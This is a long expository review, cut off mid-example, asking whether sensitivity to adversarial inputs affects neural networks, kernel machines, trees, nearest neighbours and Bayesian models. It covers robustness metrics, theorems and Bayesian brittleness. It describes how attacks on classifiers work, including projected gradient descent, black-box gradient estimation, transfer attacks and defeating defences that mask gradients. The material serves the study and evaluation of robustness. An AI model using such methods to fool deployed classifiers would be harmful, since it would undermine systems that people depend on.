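# Whether adversarial vulnerability is shared by neural networks, other statistical learners and Bayesian models

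## Two kinds of sensitivity to small changes, and how they are measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model that was right about the original gets the changed version wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker shifts a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in 2013 for their attacks on deep neural networks, the layered models behind most modern image recognition. Most later research has also concerned these networks, but *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the subject back to work on much simpler spam filters in 2004.

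If only deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, an engineer can avoid the problem by choosing another kind of learner wherever it does the job well enough. If other learners are vulnerable too, switching gains little, and protection has to come from special training, from limits on what outsiders can submit, or from not leaving the decision to the model. Learners may also differ in how vulnerable they are. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) ask whether some classes of model are fundamentally harder to attack than others, and whether the ranking depends on the data.

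Bayesian models, which start from stated beliefs and revise them using data, can be fragile in another way. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) prove in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that two almost identical Bayesian models can reach opposite conclusions from the same observations. Here the small change is to the model, whereas doctoring a photograph changes the input.

### Changing the input and changing the starting point

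Input sensitivity is how much a trained model's answer changes when its input changes slightly. For example, a speck of ink on a handwritten 1 can cause a machine that sorts letters by postcode to read it as a 7 and send the letter to the wrong town, even though the machine itself hasn't changed.

Starting-condition sensitivity is how much a learner's conclusions change when its prior beliefs, model, initial settings or training data change slightly. Suppose two doctors read the same test result for the same patient, but one assumes that 1 person in 100 has the disease and the other assumes 1 in 110. Normally they would reach nearly the same view. If they reached opposite diagnoses, the difference would come from their prior assumptions.

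Evidence that a system is sensitive to small changes in its input is not evidence that it is sensitive to small changes in its training data, or vice versa. For example, a learner that ignores its input and always returns the more common training label has zero input sensitivity. But if its training data held 501 labels of one kind and 500 of the other, switching one of the 501 to the other label would reverse every answer it gives. A fixed rule written by a person, such as "reject any application scoring below 50", has no training data to change, but raising an applicant's score from 49.9 to 50 reverses its decision.

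NIST makes a related distinction between evasion attacks, which alter the inputs of a deployed model, and poisoning attacks, which interfere with training. Poisoning exploits a learner's dependence on its starting conditions, but the attacker's changes can be large, so a successful attack does not by itself show that the learner is sensitive to small ones.

### The learners

All the models below learn from labelled examples. Most have numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts to reduce a loss, which is a score of how wrong the outputs are. If a model's output varies smoothly with its input, one can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. Attackers use this direction, though training does not.

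A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Logistic regression passes the same total through an S-shaped curve, which turns it into a probability. The gradient of the total is the list of weights, so it is the same at every input.

A support vector machine, in its basic form, is a linear classifier that places its boundary so as to leave the widest possible gap between the two classes. It becomes much more flexible as a kernel machine, a model that predicts from a weighted sum of similarities between the new input x and the training examples x₁, …, xₙ:

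f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ).

Here K is the kernel, or similarity function, and training chooses the weights α. The Gaussian kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate, with the length scale σ setting how quickly. Yadav and colleagues train such machines with three losses: squared error, which gives kernel ridge regression; the hinge loss, which gives the kernel support vector machine; and the logistic loss, which gives kernel logistic regression.

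A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training set and gives a new input the most common label among the k stored examples closest to it. With k = 1, this divides the input space into cells, one around each training example, and the predicted label changes only at the border between cells.

A decision tree passes an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one input value with a threshold, until it reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. Ensembles combine many trees. A random forest trains them separately on randomised versions of the data and pools their outputs, while boosting adds them one at a time, training each new tree to correct the errors of those before it.

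Deep networks pass the input through many layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. A network may have millions of weights or far more, and the gradient with respect to the input is easy to compute, which makes networks convenient to train and to attack.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, call nearest neighbours, trees and forests local predictors because their output depends on training points close to the input. Many of these predictors have no usable gradient, so the standard attacks on neural networks cannot be used on them.

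### Bayesian learners and the coin example

A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to the possible explanations of the data and updates them using Bayes' theorem. Owhadi and colleagues illustrate this with a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the other 101 are fair. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it ten times and gets ten heads. The learner must then calculate the probability that this is the unfair coin.

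The prior is the probability before the flips, here 1/102. The likelihood is the probability of the data under each explanation: 1 if the coin is the unfair one, and (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024 if it is fair. Averaging the likelihood over the prior gives the evidence,

Z = (1/102) × 1 + (101/102) × (1/1,024) ≈ 0.0108.

The posterior, the probability after the flips, is the unfair coin's share of that total: (1/102)/Z, or about 0.91.

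Small mistakes in the starting assumptions barely change this figure. Suppose the supposedly fair coins land tails 51% of the time, but someone believes that they are fair and that the bag holds 100 coins. That person would calculate 0.912, while the exact answer is 0.925. With enough data, even a large error has little effect. Someone who thought the bag held a million coins would put the probability at about 0.001 after ten heads, but more than 0.999 after thirty.

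Experiments on adversarial examples use two kinds of Bayesian learner. A Gaussian process places a prior over functions. A kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated, and the posterior gives a prediction and a measure of uncertainty at every new input. With the same kernel and a matching noise level, its average prediction equals that of kernel ridge regression, so the two should share much of their sensitivity to input changes. A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over its weights and averages the predictions of many weight settings, whereas an ordinary network has only one setting. This posterior is too complicated to compute exactly in practice, so researchers approximate it.

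Measuring sensitivity to starting conditions requires a distance between models. A common choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a single flip, a fair coin and one that lands heads 49% of the time are 0.01 apart. Owhadi and colleagues take all the priors within a stated distance of the original and look for the lowest and highest posterior values they yield. The conclusion is robust if the gap between these values is narrow. The usual procedure for trained networks is cruder. Researchers retrain the network with different initial weights or slightly different data and count the answers that change.

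### Norms, budgets and robust accuracy

For input sensitivity the distance is between two inputs. Let f be a classifier, x an input and y its true label, with f(x) = y. An adversarial example is an x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The two most common are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single input value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Some researchers drop the condition that the model was right about x and count any change in its answer.

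The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms permit different attacks. Digital images store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to eight steps. Changing all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image by eight steps produces an ℓ2 distance of about 0.88. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.88 could make that same faint change, or could use the whole budget on one pixel and turn it from black to nearly white. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) also uses the ℓ0 norm, which counts the altered values, and the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes. The meaning of a robustness claim is therefore unclear unless both the norm and the budget are given.

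Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the worst change found within the budget. If a model classifies 95 of 100 images correctly and an attacker finds adversarial versions of 55 of those 95, its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 40%. Researchers also report the distance from each input to its nearest adversarial example, which Yang and colleagues call the robustness radius.

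Random noise is a poor substitute for an attacker in such tests. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while a deliberate search might find it directly. They concede that norm-bounded changes are a narrow model of real threats, because a malware author can change any number of bytes as long as the program still runs and does its damage. They defend the norms on the grounds that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly also fail against attackers with fewer restrictions.

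### How attacks and defences work

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at or near the original input. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and moves back to the closest permitted point if the step has left the permitted region. The attacker repeats this tens, hundreds or thousands of times. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel moves up or down by the same amount.

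A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging the input in a random direction and then the opposite one, comparing the two losses, and averaging over many such pairs. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary between two answers, but this takes many more queries. The attacker can also use transfer, which means building an adversarial example against a substitute model and trying it on the target, where it may also work.

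The defence with the best record is adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs that an attacker has already altered. In place of the average loss on the training examples, it minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

minimise over the weights θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used PGD for the inner maximisation and reported networks that also resisted a wide range of other attacks. NIST notes that this training requires heavy computation and usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. The protection is also partly specific to the norm used in training.

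Many other defences only seemed to work because of gradient masking. A model with masked gradients resists attacks that follow its gradients, because those gradients are misleading, but another kind of attack succeeds. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some included a step with no gradient, some added randomness that made each gradient estimate unreliable, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers broke six of these defences completely and one partially.

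Masking can also arise by accident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe an image model so confident that the computed gradient was zero for almost every pixel, so PGD had almost no gradient to follow. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any answers, and revealed much lower robustness. Signs of masking include black-box attacks doing better than white-box ones, random sampling finding adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed, and a larger budget failing to raise the success rate.

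### Why the numbers are upper bounds

A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable at that input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust there, because a better search might have succeeded. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. Croce and Hein showed how loose this bound can be. They combined four attacks into a standard test, AutoAttack, and ran it on more than 50 models from published papers. Robust accuracy was below the published figure in all but one case, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

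AutoAttack has since become the usual benchmark, but the difficulty persists. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) repeats the warning that testing at a single fixed budget can lead researchers to mistake a failed attack for a robust model. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) offers a sensible way to check the attack, which is to alter the model so that it certainly has adversarial examples and then run the same attack again. If the attack misses those examples, its failure against the original model is only weak evidence of robustness.

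For some learners, robustness can be computed exactly instead of bounded. For a single-nearest-neighbour classifier, Yang and colleagues compute the distance from the input to each cell with a different label, and the smallest of these distances is the exact robustness radius. Kantchelian and colleagues translate a tree ensemble into an optimisation problem whose solution is the smallest successful change. They also prove that attacking such ensembles is computationally hard in the worst case, so the exact method can be very slow on large models. For neural networks, mathematical certificates can sometimes guarantee that no adversarial example lies within ε of a particular input. This gives a lower bound on robustness, often far below the estimate obtained from attacks.

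This unevenness can make comparisons between learners misleading. The standard attacks were developed for neural networks, and Carlini and colleagues caution that no attack is strongest against every model. A decision tree is an extreme example. Its output is constant within each of its regions, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never leaves its starting point. The tree would appear invulnerable because its measured robust accuracy would equal its clean accuracy.

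Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks tuned for neural networks may make their kernel machines look more robust than they are. They think this unlikely, because kernel machines should give the attacker a smooth function to optimise, and they add black-box attacks as a check. Their argument is reasonable for broad kernels but weaker for narrow ones, whose values and gradients both shrink towards zero away from the training points.

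The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven kinds of model, using exact solutions for the trees and the linear models but only best-effort searches for the deep network and the Gaussian support vector machine. This favored the network and the support vector machine by an unknown amount.

Differences in clean accuracy also make robustness hard to compare. Suppose one model classifies 99 of 100 images correctly before an attack and 60 after it, while another goes from 70 to 62. The second has higher robust accuracy and loses far fewer correct answers, but few people would prefer it. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same label scores 10% on a balanced ten-class task, with or without an attack. Kantchelian and colleagues dealt with this by attacking only images that all their models classified correctly, and Yadav and colleagues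 did the same in one of their comparisons. Every model then starts at 100% accuracy, but only on a selection of the easier inputs. The method works best on simple tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, where a kernel machine or a forest is about as accurate as a network on unchanged images.

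## Proofs about which classifiers must be sensitive to small input changes

The first explanation of adversarial examples was the complexity of deep networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) suggested that a network's many nonlinear layers leave "pockets" of wrong answers scattered among the possible inputs. The pockets would be so small that ordinary test images almost never land in one, but so numerous that nearly every image is close to one. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers. A real number picked at random is almost certainly not rational, but there are rational numbers as close to it as one likes.

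The team's own results were already evidence against this view, which implies that simpler learners should be safe. They attacked six models, three of them linear classifiers, on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits. The linear model with the lightest regularisation (a penalty on large weights during training) dropped to zero accuracy under an average pixel change of 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two networks with hidden layers dropped to zero at 0.058 and 0.065.

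### Why a linear score can move so far

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed nearly the opposite explanation, that networks are fragile because they are too linear. Their argument starts from a linear classifier with n inputs, whose score s = w·x + b decides the class by its sign. If an attacker adds a change δ to the input, the score moves by

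w·δ = w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ.

Under an ℓ∞ budget each δᵢ must lie between −ε and ε. To push the score up as far as possible, the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each term then adds ε|wᵢ|, and the total is

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

The attacker reverses all the signs to push the score down. If the weights have average size m, the total change in the score is εmn, so it grows in proportion to the number of inputs while the change to each input stays the same.

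Random changes move the score much less, because most of their effects cancel. If each input moves up or down by ε at random, the score typically moves by ε‖w‖₂, which is εm√n when every weight has size m. The table uses m = 0.05 and ε = 8/255.

| Inputs | Worst change to the score | Typical change from random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 784 (a 28-by-28 grey image) | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| 150,528 (a 224-by-224 colour image) | 236 | 0.6 |

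The attacker's advantage over chance is √n, or 28-fold for the small image and 388-fold for the large one. With larger changes, an attacker can fool a classifier that has only ten inputs. The blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* gives the example of a logistic regression with ten weights of 1 or −1. Moving each input by 0.5 in the direction that increases the score raises it from −3 to 2, and the probability of the wrong class from 5% to 88%.

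For logistic regression, this attack is the best possible one within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a model that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The error rate rose to 99%, though at a budget of 0.25, which allows changes that are easy to see. They then argued that modern networks consist largely of linear or nearly linear pieces, since such pieces are easy to train, and that a single step along the sign of the gradient should therefore fool them too. The step did fool them, and it took very little computation.

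### Whether the signal grows as well

A shift of 236 does not change the classifier's answer if the score started at 1,000. For a linear classifier with score s and weights w, the smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches the boundary is |s|/‖w‖₁, if we ignore the limits on pixel values. No smaller change can alter the answer. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives the corresponding guarantee for several classes. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the leading class stays ahead of a rival as long as the gap between their scores exceeds ε times the ℓ1 norm of the difference between their weights.

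Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that Goodfellow and colleagues let the attacker's shift grow with n but overlook that the score can grow with n too. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28-by-28 to 200-by-200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both had a 2.7% error rate. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took ℓ2 changes of 4.6 and 31 respectively, or roughly 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many inputs did not make the classifier easier to fool.

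They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples in any ordinary sense. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights all the pixels on the right about equally. An attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would also find that image ambiguous.

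Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different data. Enlarging an image of a digit adds pixels that repeat the same information, so the classifier's score grows as fast as the change an attacker can make to it. Suppose instead that each of n inputs averages +μ in one class and −μ in the other, with independent random noise of standard deviation 1. The most accurate rule is to add up the inputs, and it is right about 99.9% of the time when μ = 3/√n. An attacker can reverse a typical answer by shifting every input by slightly more than μ, which is 0.11 for 784 inputs but only 0.008 for 150,528. So when the evidence is spread thinly across the inputs, adding dimensions while keeping accuracy the same makes the classifier easier to fool.

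*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2015) proves upper limits on the robustness of linear and quadratic classifiers. The limit depends on a measure of how distinguishable the classes are. When that measure is small, no classifier in the family is robust, even if it is accurate.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation concerns directions in which the data hardly vary. Imagine two inputs, the first equal to 1 or −1 according to class and the second always within a few thousandths of 0. A classifier that uses only the first input can withstand any change smaller than 1. A classifier with the score x₁ + 100x₂ is just as accurate on real data, because the second term stays small, but changing both inputs by just over 0.01 reverses its answer because its boundary is tilted and almost touches the data. Since the tilt doesn't reduce accuracy, ordinary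 training does little to prevent it, although stronger regularisation limits it. The ImageNet blog post reports the same pattern in its heavily regularised linear model, which was harder to fool and also less accurate.

### Limits that apply to every classifier

The linear argument concerns one family of models, but several proofs from 2018 cover all classifiers, including networks, trees, nearest neighbours and Bayesian models, because they use only the shape of the space in which the data lie. They rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in high dimensions nearly all of a space lies close to the edge of any region that fills half of it. On a globe of radius 1, about 10% of the northern hemisphere lies within 0.1 of the equator, compared with more than 99% of the corresponding hemisphere on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions.

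Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turn this into a theorem. Suppose that the data lie on the unit sphere in n dimensions and that each class c has a bounded probability density there. Let V_c be the highest value of that density divided by the density of evenly spread points. Take any classifier and any class c to which it assigns at most half of the sphere. Then with probability at least

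1 − V_c √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

a random point from class c is either misclassified already or lies within a distance ε, measured along the surface, of a point that the classifier puts in another class.

The proof starts from the fact that the region outside class c covers at least half of the sphere. By an isoperimetric inequality, which limits how small the boundary of a region of a given size can be, widening that region by ε covers at least as much of the sphere as widening a hemisphere by ε would. Only the points left uncovered are safe from the attacker, and in high dimensions they make up a tiny share of the sphere's surface. Multiplying this share by V_c accounts for the possibility that the data are concentrated there.

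If n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and two classes each fill one hemisphere evenly, then V_c = 2. The exponential is exp(−4.995), or about 0.0068, and the bound is 1 − 2 × 0.627 × 0.0068, or about 99.2%. Two random points on this sphere are typically 1.57 apart, so a move of about 6% of that distance defeats any classifier on almost every input.

Images fit better in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. For ℓ2 changes Shafahi and colleagues obtain the bound

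1 − U_c exp(−2πε²)/(2πε),

where U_c is the highest density of the class in the cube. With ten classes that each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, U_c is 10, and an ℓ2 change of 1 succeeds on at least 99.7% of inputs however many pixels there are. Spread over 150,528 values, a change of that size moves each by 0.0026, which is less than one brightness step.

For ℓ∞ changes, which most experiments use, the theorem is much weaker. At 8/255 the same formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues show that a different proof could not strengthen the bound much, because some regions of the cube nearly meet it.

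### Whether real data meet the assumptions

The hemisphere example is weak because when an attacker pushes a point across the equator, the point really belongs to the other class, and the classifier is right to change its answer. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes two definitions that researchers use in these proofs. One, used by Shafahi and colleagues, counts any change of prediction, while the other counts only inputs at which the classifier disagrees with the true label.

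*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) avoids the problem by using data whose true labels are never in doubt. The two classes are concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the attacker must stay on the sphere where the input started. The paper proves that if a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest misclassified point is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution falls.

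In 1,000 dimensions, if a model is right 99% of the time, the average distance from a random data point to the nearest error is no more than about 0.074. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles that limit, to 0.15. Gilmer and colleagues trained three kinds of network on a 500-dimensional version, and all came close to the limit. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, yet an attacker could find errors at an average distance of 0.18. On these data, even a very low error rate makes a model fragile, and only a model with no errors avoids this.

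Real images are much less evenly spread than points on a sphere. Neighbouring pixels tend to match, so images of digits occupy a tiny part of the cube and U_c is enormous. Even in the hemisphere calculation, the guarantee at ε = 0.1 disappears once V_c exceeds 236.

Shafahi and colleagues prove that the number of pixels does not matter in itself. If each MNIST pixel becomes a b-by-b block of identical pixels, the ℓ2 change needed to fool every possible classifier grows by a factor of b, and so does the image's own ℓ2 norm. This agrees with Tanay and Griffin's results on enlarged digits. Shafahi and colleagues then compared 56-by-56 digits with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The two have almost the same number of inputs (3,136 and 3,072), but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this at least partly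 to the greater variety of the photographs, though nobody can calculate U_c for real photographs. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the attacker's strength.

Another way to describe real images is to suppose that a generative model produced them. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that each image comes from feeding d random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution, into a smooth function. Let L be the most that the image can change per unit change in those numbers. If no class covers more than half of the data, then for any classifier at least

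1 − √(π/2) exp(−η²/2L²)

of the images lie within η of an image with a different label. Setting η = 2L gives 83%. When the images are scaled to have the same typical length as the random numbers, that length is about √d, so 2L becomes relatively small as d grows, as long as L does not grow with it. The same method shows that accurate classifiers share weaknesses. If two classifiers disagree on a share δ of the data, the guarantee that one small change alters both answers is lower by only 2δ.

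The bound covers every classifier, including human vision. If people resist small input changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very large d.

Real networks are far more fragile than these limits require. On CIFAR-10, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues implies that for a quarter of images, a change of at most 10% of the image's length is enough to change the classification. Ordinary networks needed only about 0.02%, and an adversarially trained one about 0.2%. Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST. They described a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits, whereas the errors of a real network with a 0.7% error rate were at an average distance of 1.3.

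Concentration of measure therefore cannot be the main reason these networks fail, since it leaves room for far more robust ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, also concludes that it is probably not a sufficient explanation. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the geometry to image networks with random weights, and its results suggest that some fragility is present before training begins.

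### Learners that become robust with enough data

In practice, there is a gap between photographs of cats and photographs of lorries. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) assumes such a gap, with any two inputs from different classes more than 2r apart. This guarantees that some classifier is perfectly robust to changes of up to r. The paper examines which learners approach such a classifier as the training set grows.

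For a single nearest neighbour, the argument needs only the triangle inequality. Suppose there is enough data that an input x has a training example of its own class within a small distance γ. If an attacker moves x by at most r − γ, that example is at most r away. Every example of the other class started more than 2r from x, so it is now more than 2r − (r − γ) = r + γ away. The nearest neighbour therefore has the right label.

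This is consistent with the theorem about spheres. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, a classifier can be completely protected against moves of 0.1 only if V_c is at least 236 for every class that it assigns to half of the sphere or less. Classes with wide gaps between them must be crowded in this way.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's general condition covers learners that take a weighted vote among the training examples. It requires the total weight of examples beyond any fixed distance b to shrink to zero as the data grow, even at the worst point an attacker can reach within a smaller distance a. An older theorem by Charles Stone, which guarantees accuracy, requires this only at the original input, so some learners that satisfy it are accurate but fragile.

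Nearest-neighbour voting meets the stronger condition if the number of neighbours k grows more slowly than the training set. A kernel classifier also meets it if its length scale shrinks towards zero and its kernel K falls off so fast that K(cu)/K(u) tends to 0 at large distances u for every c > 1. The Gaussian kernel falls off fast enough, but the kernel 1/(1 + u²) does not, because its ratio tends to 1/c². A classifier with that kernel might still be robust, since the condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary.

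A kernel classifier can fail to be robust if its kernel stops decreasing with distance. In one example, 10% of the data sit at −1 with one label, 90% sit at 1 with the other, and the kernel is flat beyond a short distance. If an attacker moves an input from −1 to −0.7, every training example soon has the same weight there, so the 90% at 1 outvote the 10% at −1.

Histogram classifiers can also fail. They divide the space into boxes, split any box that holds too many examples, and label each box by majority vote. Suppose that one class fills the interval from 0 to 0.25, the other fills 0.5 to 1, and the two are equally common. The box from 0.25 to 0.5 never receives any examples, so it keeps a default label, which may be that of the upper class. If so, an attacker who can shift inputs by up to 0.1 can push any input between 0.15 and 0.25 into that box. Clean accuracy approaches 100%, but robust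 accuracy never exceeds 80%. A histogram classifier resembles a decision tree whose splits ignore the labels, but the result does not cover trees that use the labels to choose their splits.

When classes overlap, the most accurate classifier may have poor robust accuracy. If the likelier label alternates over distances shorter than r, a classifier that always predicts the likelier label has zero robust accuracy, while one that always gives the same answer has 50%. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri analyse a remedy proposed by Yang and colleagues, which removes the fewest training examples needed to leave opposite labels more than 2r apart. They prove that nearest neighbours and fast-decaying kernel classifiers trained on the remaining examples approach the best possible robust accuracy.

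There are two reasons for caution in applying these guarantees. The theorem covers kernel classifiers in which each training example's vote is fixed by its distance, so the proof does not extend to the kernel machines of the previous section, which learn a weight for each example. The guarantees also hold only in the limit of unlimited data, and placing a training example within about 0.1 of every point in a ten-dimensional cube takes roughly 10¹⁰ examples. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested their predictions on two-dimensional data, where a nearest-neighbour classifier approached full robustness and a histogram levelled off at about 50%.

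For a finite training set, one can instead check each prediction separately. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) proves that a nearest-neighbour prediction cannot change if the distance to the nearest example of another class exceeds the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class by more than 2κ times the size of the attack. The constant κ is 1 for ordinary straight-line distance but can be larger for a learned distance, which may stretch small changes. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies the related problem of optimal rates for such methods.

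### Robust networks that training need not find

A network with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function, including one that stays nearly flat around each training example. Goodfellow and colleagues use this fact to defend deep networks, since a linear score cannot be flat near the training examples and still differ between classes. However, ordinary training has no term that encourages the score to be flat.

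Gilmer and colleagues showed that training can move a network away from a robust solution. For the concentric spheres, they built a small network with quadratic units, whose boundary is an ellipsoid, and started it from weights that classified every point correctly. Adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 training steps, because stretching the ellipsoid in some directions reduced the average loss while making the worst case worse. With unlimited fresh data and an ordinary start, the same network reached a perfect solution, but with a million training points it did not.

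Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, prove a more general separation between the networks that exist and those that standard training can produce. They consider networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and fix the number of layers and units in advance. For certain two-class problems and suitably chosen data distributions, the following hold together with high probability once there is enough data:

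- Some network of the fixed size classifies every training and validation point correctly.
- Every network of that size gives a wrong answer near at least q of those points, after a change smaller than ε to at most two input values.
- A network of another size is correct at every one of the points and everywhere within ε of them.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that no training method with a fixed architecture, including adversarial training, can solve the problem. A better search would not help because the robust network, whose size has to grow with the data, isn't among the candidates.

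The theorem's conditions make it less alarming for networks in use. The number of data points must be at least a constant C times [q(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…]^(3/2), where q is the number of failures and N₁, N₂ and so on are the hidden layer sizes. For ten layers of 100 units and a single failure, that is more than 10³⁰ times C. The theorem also guarantees the robust network's robustness only for ε up to (Cn)⁻⁴, where n is the larger of the two data sets' sizes divided by the permitted probability of failure. If C were 1, then 10,000 points and a 10% chance of failure would give 10⁻²⁰, while one brightness step in an image is about 0.004. The theorem proves that accurate training can rule out stability in principle, but it does little to explain why image classifiers fail at 8/255.

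Finding a suitable model can be computationally hard or impossible even when one exists. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes problems in which the data contain enough information to learn a robust classifier and an efficient method can learn an accurate one, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find a robust one. Statistical-query algorithms use the data only through estimated averages, as many standard training methods do. Bastounis and colleagues prove a stronger result, that for some standard training problems a suitable network exists but no algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute it with probability above one half.

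### Why the learners still need testing

Proofs can establish that a kind of learner may be fragile, that any learner must be fragile when the data meet certain conditions, or that some learners stop being fragile with enough data. They do not show whether a particular network is more fragile than a forest or a kernel machine trained on the same photographs. Bounds that cover every classifier cannot distinguish between learners, and the guarantees for nearest neighbours require more data than anyone has for complex images. Exact calculations, where possible, describe only one trained model. Comparing kinds of learner requires experiments, such as those in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, which cover kernel machines and neural networks on eight data sets.

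## The proof that nearly identical Bayesian models can reach opposite conclusions

In the coin example, slightly wrong beliefs about the bag barely changed the learner's answer. Owhadi and colleagues prove that this stability can fail completely when the observations are decimal numbers, such as voltages, instead of heads and tails. For almost any standard model of such data, we can set a limit, however strict, on how far another model may differ from it. If the measurements are precise enough, some model within that limit still leads to a radically different conclusion from the same observations. They call this extreme sensitivity brittleness.

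The effect of a small change to a model depends on how probable the data were to begin with. In the coin example, every sequence of ten flips has a probability of about 0.00097 or more, so moving a total probability of one in a million from some sequences to others hardly affects the calculation. A voltage recorded to twelve decimal places might have a probability of only 10⁻¹² under every explanation. Moving a millionth of the probability is then more than enough to make the reading almost impossible under most explanations while leaving it possible under a few, which then receive almost all of the posterior probability.

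### A notch around the observation

The simplest example in the paper has a single observation. A quantity X lies between 0 and 1, and the learner wants to estimate its mean. Model a has one parameter, θ, whose prior is uniform between 0 and 1. Given θ, the density of X at x is

f(x, θ) = (1 − θ)(1 + r)(1 − x)^r + θ(1 + s)x^s, with r = 1/θ and s = 1/(1 − θ).

When θ is close to 1, the second term dominates and puts most of the probability near 1, so the mean of X is also close to 1. When θ is close to 0, the mean is close to 0. The learner then observes X = 1/2. Because the model is symmetric about 1/2, the posterior mean is 1/2.

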